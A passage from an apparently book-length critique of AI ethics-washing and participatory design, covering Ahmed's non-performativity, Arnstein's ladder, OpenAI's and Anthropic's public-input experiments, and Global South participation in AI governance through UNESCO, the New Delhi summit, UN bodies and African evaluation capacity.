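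More data would also leave some errors in place. The Federation of American Scientists describes how police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after software matched him to a grainy picture of someone in a hood. No amount of training data could have made that picture a sound basis for an arrest. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid installed face recognition mainly in non-white areas, so equal error rates across racial groups would not have changed who was being watched.

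Buolamwini's tests did much to prompt the search for more diverse faces, but she did not think data alone would solve the problem. Buolamwini (2019) told Congress that developing and evaluating these systems raised its own privacy and fairness concerns, and asked for a moratorium on police use until the country had proper regulation. IBM and Google acted on the part of her research that called for a better product, which they could do without giving anyone outside the company a say in how it would be used.

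### Statements that stand in for action

In *The Nonperformativity of Antiracism*, Sara Ahmed (2006) argued that many institutional statements against racism are "non-performative". They sound like commitments but commit nobody to anything, and people treat the statement as if it were the act. Her term draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who called an utterance "performative" when saying it performs the act, as when someone says "I apologise".

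Ahmed drew on interviews with staff responsible for diversity at ten British universities, and on her own experience. A law passed in 2000 required universities to write race-equality policies, and she helped write one that described racism and inequality at her institution. A national body that advised universities on equality praised the document, and the vice-chancellor congratulated the university on doing well, which turned a description of the problem into evidence of good performance. Another practitioner told her that once colleagues had policies, they believed "we've done race".

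The idea of ethics-washing fits the weakest fairness papers reasonably well. A paper can mention racial discrimination in its opening paragraph, propose an algorithm that works on any two groups, and leave readers thinking it has dealt with race. The idea fits the face scans less neatly, because IBM and Google did collect faces, and Google's scans may well have improved its phone. The ethics-washing there was narrower. Both companies described the finished product in the language of fairness, which drew attention away from how fairly they had treated the people who supplied the faces.

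Ahmed also makes a stronger claim, that such statements "work" because they don't bring about what they name. Like the claim that decolonial language weakens demands for redistribution, this one needs evidence of how people respond. Ahmed followed documents around an institution to see what people did with them. Birhane and colleagues and Abdu and colleagues only read the papers, so they can't say whether a passing reference to race placated a reviewer or reassured a manager.

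Her experience suggests a risk in CIRCSheets, a form that Mickel (2024) proposed as a remedy in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*. Developers use it to record why they chose their racial categories and what they assumed in sorting people into them. This would answer Abdu's complaint about missing reasons, but an organisation could also point to a completed form as proof that it has dealt with race.

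In *How Not to Do Things with Words* (2016), Ahmed says that such statements can be useful even when they are empty, because critics can compare them with what the organisation does. She also describes how hard that can be. At one university, the governing council decided that every internal member of an appointment panel must have diversity training, but colleagues went on saying that three trained members were enough. When the practitioner who told Ahmed the story offered to show them the minutes, they looked at her as if she had said something stupid.

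In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition. In 2023 it took on a British government contract, worth about £55 million, for a biometric system that includes face matching. Critics cited the 2020 announcement against it. IBM replied that the contract was consistent with the announcement because the system was not general purpose and was not for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

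## Participation without control

A company that wants to do more than publish an ethics statement can invite the people its AI systems affect to help design those systems. Decolonial critics are wary of such invitations, partly because colonial governments also found participation useful.

In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) give the example of British rule in Africa. In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922), the colonial governor Frederick Lugard set out indirect rule, the system in which Britain governed through local rulers. The emirs of northern Nigeria kept their courts and collected taxes, but British officials supervised them and could remove them. Britain saved money on administrators, and villagers received British orders from a ruler they already obeyed. Colonial governments claimed legitimacy in this way "under the veneer of participation",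 as Birhane and colleagues put it.

The appearance of local rule was less convincing in south-eastern Nigeria, where many Igbo communities had no chiefs and British officials appointed some anyway. In late 1929 thousands of women rose up against these "warrant chiefs" and against a tax they feared was coming. Colonial forces killed about fifty of them.

In a design workshop, as under colonial rule, an authority can choose who takes part, keep the important decisions for itself, and then cite the participants' involvement as a reason for everyone else to accept the result. The comparison is limited to this claim to legitimacy, since workshops are not imposed by military force and participants can leave.

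### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participants' power is the "ladder of citizen participation", which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 after advising the US Department of Housing and Urban Development on involving residents in programmes for poor neighbourhoods. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because residents may receive information, give opinions or even sit on a committee, but can't make anyone act on what they say. On the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, residents can bargain with officials, outvote them or run the programme themselves.

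Birhane and colleagues quote Arnstein, who wrote that participation without redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Officials can claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit, so the process preserves the status quo. Birhane and colleagues also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate, you participate, he participates" and ending with "they profit".

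In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) use a ladder-like scale that runs from consulting people to letting them own the project, but they don't assume, as a ladder implies, that higher is always better. This seems sensible, since patients may want a say in whether their hospital buys diagnostic software, but few will want to choose its training algorithm. If they can't affect the purchase either, though, asking for their opinion leaves the hospital with as much power as before.

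### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane, Moss and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned against "participation-washing", or presenting work, consultation or data collection as shared power when participants control little. To show how it happens, they distinguished three kinds of participation.

Participation as work covers what people do, knowingly or not, to make an AI system function. ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million pictures, helped start the current era of AI. It depended on photographers who had put their pictures online and on more than 49,000 labellers in 167 countries. People who have picked out photographs to prove to a website that they are human have probably done a little unpaid labelling too. In the longer version of the paper, Sloane and colleagues (2022) add the example of face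 scans that Google's contractors collected in exchange for gift cards.

In participation as consultation, an organisation runs an occasional workshop, hackathon or online survey, and the relationship ends with the event. Participation as justice means a long partnership that tackles the causes of harm, for example by giving people a way to seek redress. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this, and say that "design justice" inside a corporation can almost seem an oxymoron.

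A company blurs the differences between labour, consultation and partnership when it describes its labellers as a community of contributors, or an afternoon's workshop as co-design. It gets the moral credit for a long partnership while remaining free to hire or consult other people instead.

Sloane and colleagues want the industry to recognise data work as participation, in the hope that this will bring consent, a way to opt out and fair pay. The risk is that a company could adopt the word without paying fairly. Interviewees in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) already counted contributing data and moderating content as forms of participation, and the study reports that data workers felt exploited and that practitioners found their own efforts hollow. Birhane and colleagues use the word more strictly. "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating," they write, which excludes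 most people whose posts and photographs end up in training data. For the labellers at Sama, "worker" is probably the more useful term, since employment law gives rights to workers but not to participants.

Researchers and employees developed participatory design in Scandinavia in the 1970s to give workers more control over the technology they used. According to Birhane and colleagues, large American office technology companies then adopted the methods mainly to improve products and save time and money. Customers got better equipment, but the people who helped design it did not necessarily gain anything.

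Sloane and colleagues think the economics of AI make the problem worse, because the industry makes its money by selling the same system in many places at little extra cost. A company learns little about Dhaka from a consultation in Nairobi, so it would need a new one for each market, and companies scale up precisely to avoid expenses like that. Laura Forlano, who co-wrote the original warning, is also a co-author of *Participatory AI & Social Justice* (Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which six years later still describes participation as mostly short-term and consultative, or even "a mask for hidden labour".

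### From the choice of problem to the profit

Whether participants have power depends a good deal on when they join a project. In an essay for the Technical University of Munich, Sharvari Bondre describes research on job placement in Danish municipalities. Data scientists assumed at the outset that they would build algorithms to profile individual job seekers, but caseworkers thought the problem was contradictions in how the organisation worked, which profiling would not fix.

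Suppose a company builds such a tool for one city anyway, invites job seekers to take part, and later sells it to other cities. Their influence might look like this:

| Stage | What job seekers can do | What the company or the city decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Nothing, because they arrive after the city has ordered a prediction tool | Whether to buy software or hire more caseworkers |
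| Collecting data | Correct their own files, if the law lets them | Which records to use |
| Building the model | Very little | What to predict, and which score triggers action |
| Designing the screen | Say how it should display and explain the score | Whether people get a score at all |
| Testing | Point out mistakes | Which mistakes to fix |
| Using the system | Complain or appeal | Whether to keep it |
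| Selling it elsewhere | Nothing | Price, customers and what to do with the profit |

Their comments during testing could matter a great deal, for instance if they notice that the software treats years spent raising children as a lack of motivation. But nobody has asked them whether the money would do more good spent on caseworkers. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public spaces, concludes that participation must begin when a city commissions and buys a system. People who join after officials have fixed the goals and datasets have little power to change either, and tend to see the exercise as tokenism.

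The poster's complaint was about the last row. A job seeker may get a voucher for attending, while the company can sell the version she improved to every other city in the country.

### Masakhane and the Data Cards Playbook

Some projects share far more power than this. Birhane and colleagues describe one by Masakhane, a grassroots network that works on African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries helped organise its machine translation research. The network set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles, so someone who began by supplying sentences in her own language could later help build a model. Participants voted on the agendas of public meetings. The project produced 46 benchmarks (standard tests of translation quality) for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

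Within the project, this is close to the top of Arnstein's ladder, but participants have no power over how outsiders use the results. A company with more data and more computers can use the open results to build a commercial translator without owing the speakers anything. Birhane and colleagues fear that corporations would then become "the legitimate arbiters of African languages", though they do not name a company that has done this. But openness also lets a student in Lagos use the same benchmarks, and a Yoruba speaker gains from a good translator whoever sells it. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, another of the paper's cases, judged the risk differently and kept control of its language recordings.

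Birhane and colleagues' remaining case is Google's Data Cards Playbook. A data card summarises what a dataset contains and where it came from, and the playbook offers templates and group activities for writing one, such as working out who will read it. Participants have clear tasks and roles, which the designers set in advance. This is a reasonable way to produce good documentation, but Birhane and colleagues say it leaves little if any room to negotiate the larger purpose. Someone could use a well-documented dataset to build a system that targets refugees, and the participants' careful documentation would make that system work better.

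Masakhane's members helped decide what to work on and could object to how the work was going, while people who follow the playbook improve the description of a dataset that somebody else wanted. Neither group controls what others do with the result. Voting at meetings cannot give them that control, which would require a licence or a contract.

"Power to the People?" has seven authors, six of whom worked at Google or DeepMind. Its case study attributes the playbook to "a team of researchers" without mentioning that the team was at Google, which readers ought to know. Still, the case study frankly criticizes a colleague's product. The paper also says that industry's heavy influence on calls for participation has raised fears of participation-washing. It says less about what could make an employer like Google or DeepMind share control.

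### How much power participants have had

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by discussing which features it should use, and only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Another 2023 review, which *Participatory AI* (2025) summarises, applied Arnstein's ladder to academic work and also found that most of it informed or consulted people.

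None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI as a solution, but this may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues selected them. They searched for papers that described the design of an AI system. If participants had persuaded a research team not to use AI, the team would probably have written a different paper or none at all.

The interviewees mostly wanted to do better. They blamed budgets, deadlines, management targets and, in universities, the pressure to publish quickly. One admitted to starting with the people who were easy to reach and leaving out the group the project was most meant to help. Another thought full participation would require people to come to the office and make every decision alongside the team. Nobody was asking for that, and setting the standard so high makes it easier to excuse falling short.

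Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects and found participation in formulating the problem in 85 of them, in governance in 72, in model training in 16 and in model development in nine. The figure of 85 is far higher than Delgado's eight out of 80, but the difference may reflect how the projects were selected. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and left out those that merely tested products on users. The catalogue also records whether people took part at a stage, with much less detail on how far their views prevailed. Mushkani warns against treating it as a census. Half the projects were in North America and Europe, compared with 16 in Africa and seven in Latin America, partly because the searches relied on sources in English and German.

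Evidence from companies suggests that they are consulting users more, but mostly late in the process. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) found little evidence from before 2022 that practitioners were involving users, and a growing number of documented examples since 2023, though involving them early remained difficult. Involving the wider public is rarer. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a study of practitioners whom researchers chose because they favoured public participation. Even they seldom reported any at their own workplaces, and they often cited the time and money it would take.

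Large general-purpose models add another obstacle, because a company has usually finished most of the system before a community sees it. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops run by the company Gooey.AI and the Goethe-Institut in India. More than 200 participants, many of them artists, trained small add-ons that changed an existing image generator's output. When they had asked ordinary models for Mughal miniatures, they often got generic scenes of an Indian royal court. With their add-ons, they made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. At a workshop in London, participants could also choose whether to share their datasets for training future models. Participants had real influence over the pictures and their own data, but not over the commercial models underneath, whose training data they couldn't inspect, and they often remarked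 on that limit.

### OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs"

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide on an outcome". OpenAI said in the same announcement that the results would not be binding, at least for the time being, which left the final decision with the company.

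OpenAI supplied a list of questions, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice and how an image generator should depict "a CEO". Teams could write their own questions, but the grants covered only how models behave. The company acknowledged that the public might also have views on AI's economic impact and on who receives its benefits, but left those subjects for later. It told applicants that improving the process mattered more than the answers, and it listed participation-washing among the dangers they should guard against.

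OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes a scheme that drew nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance picked ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. One team produced guidelines, including on vaccines, that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. Several teams found that opinions changed from day to day. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. In the Philippines, a team from the news organisation Rappler struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog and other local languages because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's own Whisper handled them badly.

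OpenAI published the teams' code and set up a "Collective Alignment" group to continue the work, but announced no change to ChatGPT's rules. VentureBeat asked a fair question in its headline, *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*, and the group's next project provides a partial answer.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed five to 20 prompts each. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. OpenAI picked the prompts and generated the answers. It then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may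 have raised agreement above what a neutral reading of the Spec would have produced.

Researchers, and in some cases an AI model, turned the disagreements into proposals. OpenAI staff then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also showed substantial support for political content tailored to particular groups and for erotica for consenting adults. The company rejected the tailored political content because it feared mass political targeting, and it put off allowing erotica.

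OpenAI may well have been right about political targeting, because someone who ranks four answers to a single prompt has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. But the case shows that OpenAI held the power. It adopted the public's view when that view clarified an existing rule, and overrode it when the two disagreed. When it published the results, OpenAI said that changes to rules higher in its hierarchy were less likely to succeed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the procedure explicit. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, a group drawn from several departments approves it, and public feedback is one source of ideas among several.

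This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. It is hard to call it deception, because OpenAI published the terms, the data and a list of the method's weaknesses, but calling the programme "democratic" overstates what it delivered. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that such approaches can be democratic in name only, depending on how a company turns people's input into rules, a step that employees carried out in this case.

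### Who speaks for a community

Even with a binding vote, participants might not represent the interests of others in their community. Lugard's emirs belonged to the society they ruled and knew it far better than any British official did, but they had interests that the farmers who paid their taxes did not share.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, of Georgetown University, calls the general pattern "elite capture". (He is not the Táíwò who wrote *Against Decolonisation*.) The term comes from research on development aid, where it described prominent locals taking control of money meant for the poor. In *Elite Capture* (2022), Táíwò extends it to political movements and to knowledge. The better-off members of any group tend to control what was supposed to serve everyone in it, even without any plot or bad intentions.

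Táíwò mainly criticises the habit of deferring to whichever person in the room belongs to a marginalised group. He agrees that people learn things from experiencing injustice that others miss. But he argues that somebody has already decided who gets into the room, and that the people with the most to say about prisons or refugee camps are usually still confined there. Deference also lets everyone else avoid responsibility, since they only have to listen. Táíwò prefers what he calls constructive politics, which judges a process by what it builds. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents needed the lead removed from their tap water more than they needed a respectful audience, and worked with scientists to prove that it was there.

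AI projects are open to this kind of capture because researchers often choose the participants. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 projects and found that AI researchers or practitioners usually recruited the participants, who were mostly data workers and people who would use the system. One team building a tool for healthcare workers left out the patients. Many papers did not fully explain how the researchers found participants, so readers can't tell whom those people might represent. Kim and colleagues then interviewed five AI researchers from their own networks and nobody from the communities, a gap they acknowledge. Bondre adds that projects often fill up with educated people who are comfortable with technology, and then claim to represent a whole community.

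Such people are still useful. A Hausa-speaking lawyer will catch errors in a Hausa chatbot that nobody in California would notice, even if her life is nothing like a herder's. Elected politicians are also richer and better educated than most of their voters, but voters can remove a politician who stops representing them. A community can't remove a spokesperson picked by a company, and replacing one hand-picked panel with a more diverse one doesn't give it that power.

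### Is some participation better than none?

One of Delgado's interviewees conceded that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that two hours was "better than nothing". This argument has considerable merit. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, argues that outsiders notice failures that developers are known to miss, because the relevant knowledge is spread among many kinds of people. If someone reports that a speech recogniser can't understand her grandmother and the company fixes the fault, her report helps other grandmothers too, even though she has no seat on the company's board.

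Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a more ambitious kind of consultation in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). It asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. It then condensed the results into a "constitution" of 75 principles, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the company's own constitution. About half of the content of the two constitutions overlapped. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public's model performed equally well and was less biased. The public's principles tended to describe what a model should do, and the company's more often described what it should avoid, so the phrasing may explain some of the difference. One comparison can't separate the effect of the phrasing from that of the content. The result still counts against the fear that listening to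 ordinary people must make a system worse.

In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Disabled users may have benefited, but the public had no way to make Anthropic adopt any of the other principles.

The argument that consultation is better than nothing is sound when nothing is the alternative. Critics worry that a company will offer consultation in place of something stronger, such as a law or a union agreement, and that people will accept it. Nobody has shown how often this happens, and a workshop could just as easily introduce job seekers to one another and help them organise. Defenders of consultation also tend to overlook the burden on participants, who give up time and sometimes describe painful experiences. Project teams that ask for two hours can at least pay participants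 for the time and tell them beforehand which decisions are still open.

Birhane and colleagues strongly support participation but would exclude some questions from it. Citizens of a democracy have a right to shape the rules they live under, and officials answer to them. An exercise organised by a private company can't replace that, especially where the state may use force. OpenAI likewise describes its own programme as a complement to regulation. For example, residents who test a face recognition system for the police can report that it keeps mistaking their neighbours for one another, and the manufacturer should listen. But the council those residents elect should decide whether the police have the system at all.

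## The Global South's seats in AI governance

Governments can take part in decisions about AI without controlling them. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, calls this the "paradox of participation". Png, who also co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, borrowed the phrase from research on development aid, which had found little evidence that participation made the poorest people better off. An international body can invite delegates from Africa and Latin America and publicise how many came, while richer countries keep control of the agenda, the money and the final decision.

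Much of Png's evidence concerns the resources available to each participant. By one count, 58 per cent of AI policy and governance frameworks came from Europe and North America and 1.4 per cent from Africa. Foreign telecoms companies own most of Africa's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres. International bodies often expect civil society groups to contribute to consultations unpaid, which favours groups that can afford it. This shows that Southern delegates start from a weak position, but she doesn't follow a Southern proposal through a negotiation to see who blocked it.

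Png proposes three roles that would give Southern participants more influence. The first is to challenge rules that exclude them, such as those in trade and patent law. The second is to act as experts on the harm that AI does where they live. For example, South Africa's smart identity card reminds some citizens of the register that the apartheid government used to classify them by race, and a privacy checklist written in Brussels would probably not cover that association. The third is to supply other ways of governing, such as sharing decisions with affected communities or bargaining through the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries at the UN. Png wants international bodies to formalize these roles and pay participants for their time, but she says less about why powerful governments would agree.

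### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, tried harder than most to include poorer countries. In March 2020 its director-general appointed 24 experts from all its regions to draft a text on AI ethics. CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a public deliberation, led from Montréal, with 611 participants from more than 54 countries. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), 102 member states attended the negotiations. All 193 members adopted the text in November 2021.

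The United States had left UNESCO in 2018 and attended the negotiations as an observer. The government with authority over most of the largest AI companies therefore had no vote on the text and did not commit to following it.

Much of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) would please a decolonial critic. The member states acknowledge that poorer countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". They declare that nobody should subordinate a community at any stage of an AI system's life, and that technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced". They also recommend ways to bring poorer countries into international talks, including "the provision of funds".

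But states apply all of this "on a voluntary basis", and the text doesn't specify a sum or who has to pay it. UNESCO's constitution requires members to put a recommendation before their national authorities and report on what they have done about it, but those authorities can decide to do nothing. For example, the members agreed that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, and IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of them were known to be using it for that purpose.

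Since then UNESCO has helped governments assess how ready their laws, institutions and workforce are for AI. One result is UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Chile's government introduced an AI bill in 2024 following UNESCO's recommendations, although the bill also resembles the EU's AI Act. A readiness assessment can show what a country lacks, but not whether a system already in use treats people fairly.

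The auditing organisation Eticas has put the Recommendation to more practical use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes 13 assessments of AI systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific whose criteria draw on it. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields, the auditors advised balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before releasing them. The Recommendation, though voluntary, helped bring about these useful changes. However, a German development programme had paid for the work, and the developers were free to ignore the advice.

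### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. It was the first held in the Global South. The earlier summits had focused more on the dangers of AI, while India emphasized "impact and distribution of benefits among nations", in the words of *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

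Ninety states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the final declaration, according to the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The declaration covers a charter on access to basic AI resources, a platform for copying successful uses of AI, a shared library of safety tools, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of principles. All of these are voluntary, and in most cases the signatories only "take note" of them. The declaration includes no funding amount, deadline or way of checking progress. It also does not mention data workers' pay or data ownership.

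The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris. Both signed this one, as did China and Russia. That was a success for Indian diplomacy, though the declaration must have been easier to sign because it imposed no obligations.

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that Indian and foreign companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments, one to share aggregated information about how people use AI and one to improve testing across languages and settings. Better tests in Hindi or Yoruba could help hundreds of millions of people, but the companies made no binding promise to let anyone else run them.

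The headline of Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also mentions a "$200 billion boost", but the declaration doesn't commit any of that money to Malawi or Bolivia. India also gained something more concrete for itself during the summit by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure supplies of computer chips and counter China's AI industry. Its membership is hard to reconcile with the ambition, which *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) attributes to India, of being a counterweight to both the United States and China. Still, India made a deal that most of the other signatories are too small or too poor to make.

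New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, made the grander claim that "the world adopted" the declaration, and celebrated a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI Pledge" within 24 hours. Some of the students who took the pledge may have learned something from it, but it put no duty on any ministry or company.

Critics had complained about the AI summits before the series reached India. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* reports preliminary conclusions from events that brought together more than 500 people. The conclusions were that Northern companies and governments had captured the summits from Bletchley to Paris, and that the participation of civil society, especially from the South, was "largely symbolic".

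*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) distinguishes between being invited to a summit and being able to shape its agreements. By that standard, the New Delhi summit was an advance, because a Global South government chose the subject and invited the participants. Being invited without that influence better describes most of its guests, who left with a declaration about sharing AI's benefits but no new claim to computing resources or funding.

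### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN gives every country a seat, and in February 2026 its General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* says they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, will serve for three years and will report annually on AI's opportunities and risks. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists at least eight African countries among the proposed experts' countries.

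Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, by a former employee of the UN's nuclear agency, objects that most of the experts it examined had studied in North America or Europe and spent their careers mainly in the North. In the United Nations' *Panel Members*, for example, the member listed for Nigeria is a professor in Canada, and the member for Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in Missouri. This is weak evidence that they will neglect the countries they come from, and panel members don't represent governments anyway. The essay has a better argument from its author's time at the nuclear agency, where senior officials came from countries that had few scientists or laboratories of their own in the field. Such officials can vote on technical standards that their countries can't easily check.

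The UN has also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In a statement to it on 19 March 2026, Thobekile Matimbe of the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative asked that Southern civil society have a role in setting priorities and the resources to take part, according to CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue*. UNESCO's members made a similar recommendation for poorer countries in 2021. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make anyone provide the money, because the panel's role is advisory and the dialogue is a forum for discussion.

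### Who can test AI systems

A government that can't test an AI system has to trust the company that sells it or the countries that can test it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined how far this is true in Africa. They searched for AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users, and found 12 with enough documentation to analyse. For each, they recorded who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, funding and access to models. They also studied three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes that has Kenya as its only African member.

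Four of the 12 projects show the pattern:

| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety test in ten languages | Institutions outside Africa | Institutions outside Africa | None |
| Joint test of AI agents | Partly Kenya | Institutions outside Africa | Minimal |
| Uhura, a test of truthfulness and scientific knowledge in African languages | Africans | Institutions outside Africa | Partial |
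| SAfriSenti, a study of how well models recognise sentiment | Africans | Africans | High |

In the joint test of AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and received credit as co-authors. But there is no record that Kenya ran any models, and the institutes leading the exercise supplied the scoring tools. The automated scorers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Uhura's team relied partly on free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models, and the company could decline to offer more.

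Adan and colleagues admit that the link between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also rely on published documents, which may omit some of what Kenya did and don't show whether it wanted a larger role. Canada, a rich country, had no documented part in running models either.

Expensive hardware is not always the obstacle either. A team in Barcelona used a single consumer graphics card to test software for reading fetal ultrasound scans on images from hospitals in five African countries. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were named as co-authors because they collected the images, but none designed the study or did the analysis.

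Galdon Clavell and Magaard studied how often anyone checks the AI systems that governments and companies already use. They counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have identified 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. In sub-Saharan Africa, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published independent audit. They contrast this with the 524 firms that sell AI assurance in Britain, but the comparison is uneven because a firm can sell a lot of assurance without publishing an audit.

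An audit by Eticas shows the kinds of flaws that can go unnoticed. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children. The model was supposed to predict the risk that someone would violate their rights, but it actually predicted which children would enter a programme that separated them from their families, because that was easiest to predict. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, but at the threshold that triggered an alert, the model missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. It also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training data contained nobody of that age. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

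The ministry in this case had a lot of power over the system, so giving Southern governments more control would not have been enough to inform the families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to require independent evaluation and to write a commitment to publish the results into the contract, before anyone knows the findings. They have an interest in this, because Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. The proposal is still sensible, but it would give institutions based mostly in the North another condition to impose on Southern governments. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge this risk and say that the countries where the systems operate must build and hold the capacity to evaluate them. Adan and colleagues similarly want each participant in joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead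 part of the work.

### What a weak seat can lead to

Defenders of voluntary agreements can reply that states rarely accept binding rules at the first attempt. UNESCO's members said that new norms "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations", and this has happened in other fields. In 2001 African governments and their allies persuaded the World Trade Organization to declare that its patent rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health. Lawyers disputed the declaration's legal force, but it led to a waiver in 2003 and eventually to an amendment of the rules. Png cites historical research showing that Southern states have shaped more global norms than they usually get credit for.

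African governments' seats at the World Trade Organization gave them leverage that they lack at an AI summit. WTO members decide by consensus, so poorer countries could have held up the new round of trade talks that rich countries wanted.

Southern countries may have more leverage over AI governance than it seems. *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that rules on AI will work only if they are global, because dangerous users can move or hide. If so, the countries writing the rules need everyone else's cooperation. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) adds that shutting out countries that can't build advanced AI would anger many voters in rich countries, some of which have large immigrant communities from the South. This pressure is probably weak, since rich countries have excluded poorer ones from many decisions without much objection from their voters.

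### Governments with aims of their own

Countries in "the Global South" want different things, though the discussion so far treats them as if they all wanted the same thing. Global Network Initiative's *Mapping Faultlines* reports that some speakers at its discussions rejected the term as a label that outsiders had imposed on very different countries. India wants chips and investment, while a small island state may mainly want to avoid paying for AI in dollars. A government's interests can also conflict with those of its citizens.

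Decolonial language can hide that conflict. In 2023 India's government replaced the criminal code that Britain had imposed in 1860, and ministers presented the change as an end to colonial law. The new code drops the word "sedition", an offence the British had used against Gandhi, but it punishes acts that endanger India's "sovereignty or unity and integrity", which critics say covers much of the same conduct. Business leaders use such language too. In 2019 Mukesh Ambani, whose company owns India's largest mobile network, called for a movement against "data colonisation" by foreign corporations. Indian control of Indian data would benefit his company whether or not it helped its customers.

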